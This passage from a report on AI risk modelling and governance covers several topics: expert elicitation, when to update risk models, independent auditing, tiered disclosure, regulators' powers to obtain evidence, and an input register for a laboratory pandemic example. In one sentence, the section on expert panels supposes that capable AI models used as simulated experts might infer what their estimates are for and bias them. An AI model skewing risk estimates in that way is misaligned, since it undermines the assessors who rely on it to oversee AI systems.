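The 22 experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop saw several problems with such evidence. Incident reports often say that an attack happened without describing the tools involved, and databases of software flaws typically do not record whether AI played a part. A baseline without AI will also become harder to find as more attackers use it. Researchers may then have to rely on trials with volunteers, like the one with laboratory novices.

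Few experts understand both AI and a field such as virology, and it is unclear whether good general forecasters can answer highly technical questions about either. Experts simulated by AI models are cheaper, but Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity, because those models belong to the same family of technology as the systems being assessed. More capable models might also infer what the estimates are for and bias them. Relying on simulated experts alone for a key input would therefore be unwise.

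### Keeping assumptions up to date

Workshop participants wanted modellers to record the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for those assumptions, and how confident the modellers are. The people maintaining the model can then see which assumptions new information undermines. For example, such a record for SaferAI's cyber models would have listed the assumption that people start every attack. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 would have been a clear reason to review that assumption.

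The participants did not agree on how often to update a model, but they generally thought a fixed schedule was not enough. They suggested updating it after events such as the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new kind of attack. The NRC cites a rule that requires holders of one type of reactor licence to upgrade their risk models every four years. If the time horizon of AI systems kept doubling every four months, it would double twelve times between upgrades. A schedule is still useful because people can miss an event that should prompt an update.

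### Separating builders from auditors

Some workshop participants thought that AI developers should produce at least a basic risk model, which outside evaluators would check, challenge or extend. This resembles the division of work between reactor operators and peer reviewers. Participants also warned against letting an organisation audit a developer that buys its services. Jackson and colleagues suggest assigning evaluators at random as one safeguard, so that developers cannot choose lenient ones.

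The people who best understand a technology have often worked on it, and the NRC acknowledges that it can be difficult to combine absolute independence with enough expertise. Its guidance forbids reviewers to assess work that they did or supervised, but it does not exclude everyone from the industry, and it calls for the plant's own specialists to help the reviewers understand unusual designs. A similar rule would suit AI, where excluding everyone who has ever worked for a developer could leave too few qualified auditors. Reviewers could still share the industry's assumptions, so a review team should also include someone from another field.

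### What to disclose, and to whom

Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the general findings and trusted technical bodies see the details. Participants suggested that a model's structure may often be more useful to share than its parameter values, which tend to be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere.

Someone who saw only the laboratory model's list of pathways, without the numbers, could notice that theft was missing but could not tell whether adding it would put the result over the limit. A developer could therefore publish the model's structure and say which assumptions could reverse its conclusion, while a trusted body checks the confidential values. Some structural details would also have to stay confidential, because a detailed model of an attack could help someone carry it out.

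Developers also have reasons to keep quiet about a risk they have not yet fixed, since disclosure could lead to lawsuits or damage their reputation. Participants proposed "safe harbour" rules to protect those who report in good faith. They also wanted an independent body to collect reports, and cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was set up because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators.

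Another proposal was a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that would compare models from different teams and give an overall assessment. The participants recognised that such a body could come under pressure to produce low estimates. The climate panel works by consensus, and governments with an interest in low estimates have put pressure on it. AI developers and their governments would have similar incentives.

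### Powers to obtain evidence about AI

These proposals only work if someone can get the evidence. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose AI model to provide documents and information. If these are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the source code. Its enforcement powers over these developers took effect in August 2026. These powers are well suited to testing what a model can do, but the Commission cannot learn from a developer's files how many groups are planning attacks.

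US states rely more on disclosure and audits. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires developers to publish risk assessments, and New York's RAISE Act requires them to report critical safety incidents. The New York law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's audits start in 2028, so they cannot settle a dispute about a system a developer wants to release now. California's registry of auditors may make a suitable auditor easier to find, but the auditor also needs access to the evidence behind the key inputs.

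Voluntary access could come sooner. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator could see failed tests and internal disagreements that never appear in a published report. But the company could limit or withdraw this access, and an evaluator who depends on its goodwill may hesitate to criticise it. The arrangement would be more credible if someone other than the company paid the evaluators and they could report concerns to a regulator without the company's permission.

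Secrecy makes these problems harder to solve. A government may have intelligence on attackers that it will not show to a developer, while the developer has usage logs that it does not want to give to the government. Neither can then estimate the risk properly. A small body cleared to see both could combine them, but the public would have to trust its conclusion. Publishing the model's structure and having a second cleared team repeat the calculation would reduce the need for that trust.

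### An input register for the laboratory example

An input register collects this information in one table. The register below assumes the regulator compares the mean frequency, 0.00167 pandemics a year, with the limit of 0.002, so its break-even values are closer to the current inputs than they would be for the central estimate.

| Input and current value | Class | Break-even value | Best evidence | Supplier | Possible challenger |
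|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of laboratories: 10 | Uncertain parameter | 13 (12 gives a result just inside the limit) | Licence records and inspections | Regulator | Anyone who knows of an unlisted laboratory |
| Escapes per laboratory per year: 0.002 | Uncertain parameter | 0.0028 | Pooled incident logs and routine blood tests | Laboratories | Biosafety researchers with other records |
| Chance that an escape starts a pandemic: 0.05 | Uncertain parameter | 0.086 | Records of past escapes and outbreak simulations | Epidemiologists | A second team with different data |
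| Interval for that chance: a factor of 4 either way | Range of an uncertain parameter | A factor of 5.5 | Experts' past accuracy | Expert panel | Statisticians or a second panel |
| Limit: 0.002 a year | Value choice | 0.00167 | Evidence alone cannot settle it | Regulator or parliament | The public |
| The mean must meet the limit | Value choice | A rule that demands more than about 75% confidence | Evidence alone cannot settle it | Regulator or parliament | The public |
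| Every pandemic counts the same | Value choice | None, while the limit applies to frequency | Evidence alone cannot settle it | Regulator or parliament | The public |
| Only laboratories in this country count | Structural assumption (scope) | Foreign laboratories add 0.00033 a year | Other countries' licence and incident records | Foreign regulators | Neighbouring governments |
| Escapes happen independently of one another | Structural assumption | None, because clustering does not change the mean | Dates and causes of escapes | Laboratories | Inspectors |
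| Leakier laboratories do not hold more dangerous viruses | Structural assumption | A link that raises the mean by 20% | Escape records and virus inventories for each laboratory | Laboratories | Inspectors and virologists |
| Errors in the two main estimates are independent | Structural assumption | A correlation of 0.39 | Experts' estimates of one input, given a value for the other | Expert panel | Statisticians |
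| The escape rate is constant over time | Structural assumption | A rise of 20% | Maintenance and incident records | Laboratories | Engineers and former staff |
| Escapes rise in proportion to the number of laboratories | Structural assumption | None with ten laboratories; an exponent of about 1.9 with eleven | Comparisons between countries | Foreign regulators | Biosafety researchers |
| Nobody steals a virus | Structural assumption (known omission) | One theft in 900 years, if 30% of thefts start a pandemic | Stock checks, security tests and police records | Laboratories and police | Independent security testers |
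| There are no other causes | Completeness uncertainty | Other causes add one pandemic in 3,000 years | Near-miss reports | Laboratory staff | Anyone who can describe a plausible route |

The laboratories supply much of the evidence, so the regulator should have the power to inspect their records rather than rely only on what they choose to send. It should start with the questions it can answer quickly. Better data on the escape rate could take decades to collect, but within months inspectors could compare each laboratory's escape record with its stock of viruses, and security testers could examine the theft route.

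The regulator should assess the rows together. An eleventh laboratory would raise the mean to 0.00183, and a theft rate of one in 1,500 years would raise it to 0.00187. Each change alone is within the limit, but together they would exceed it, with a mean of 0.00203. When the regulator receives a new licence application, it should therefore rerun the whole model with its latest estimate for theft.
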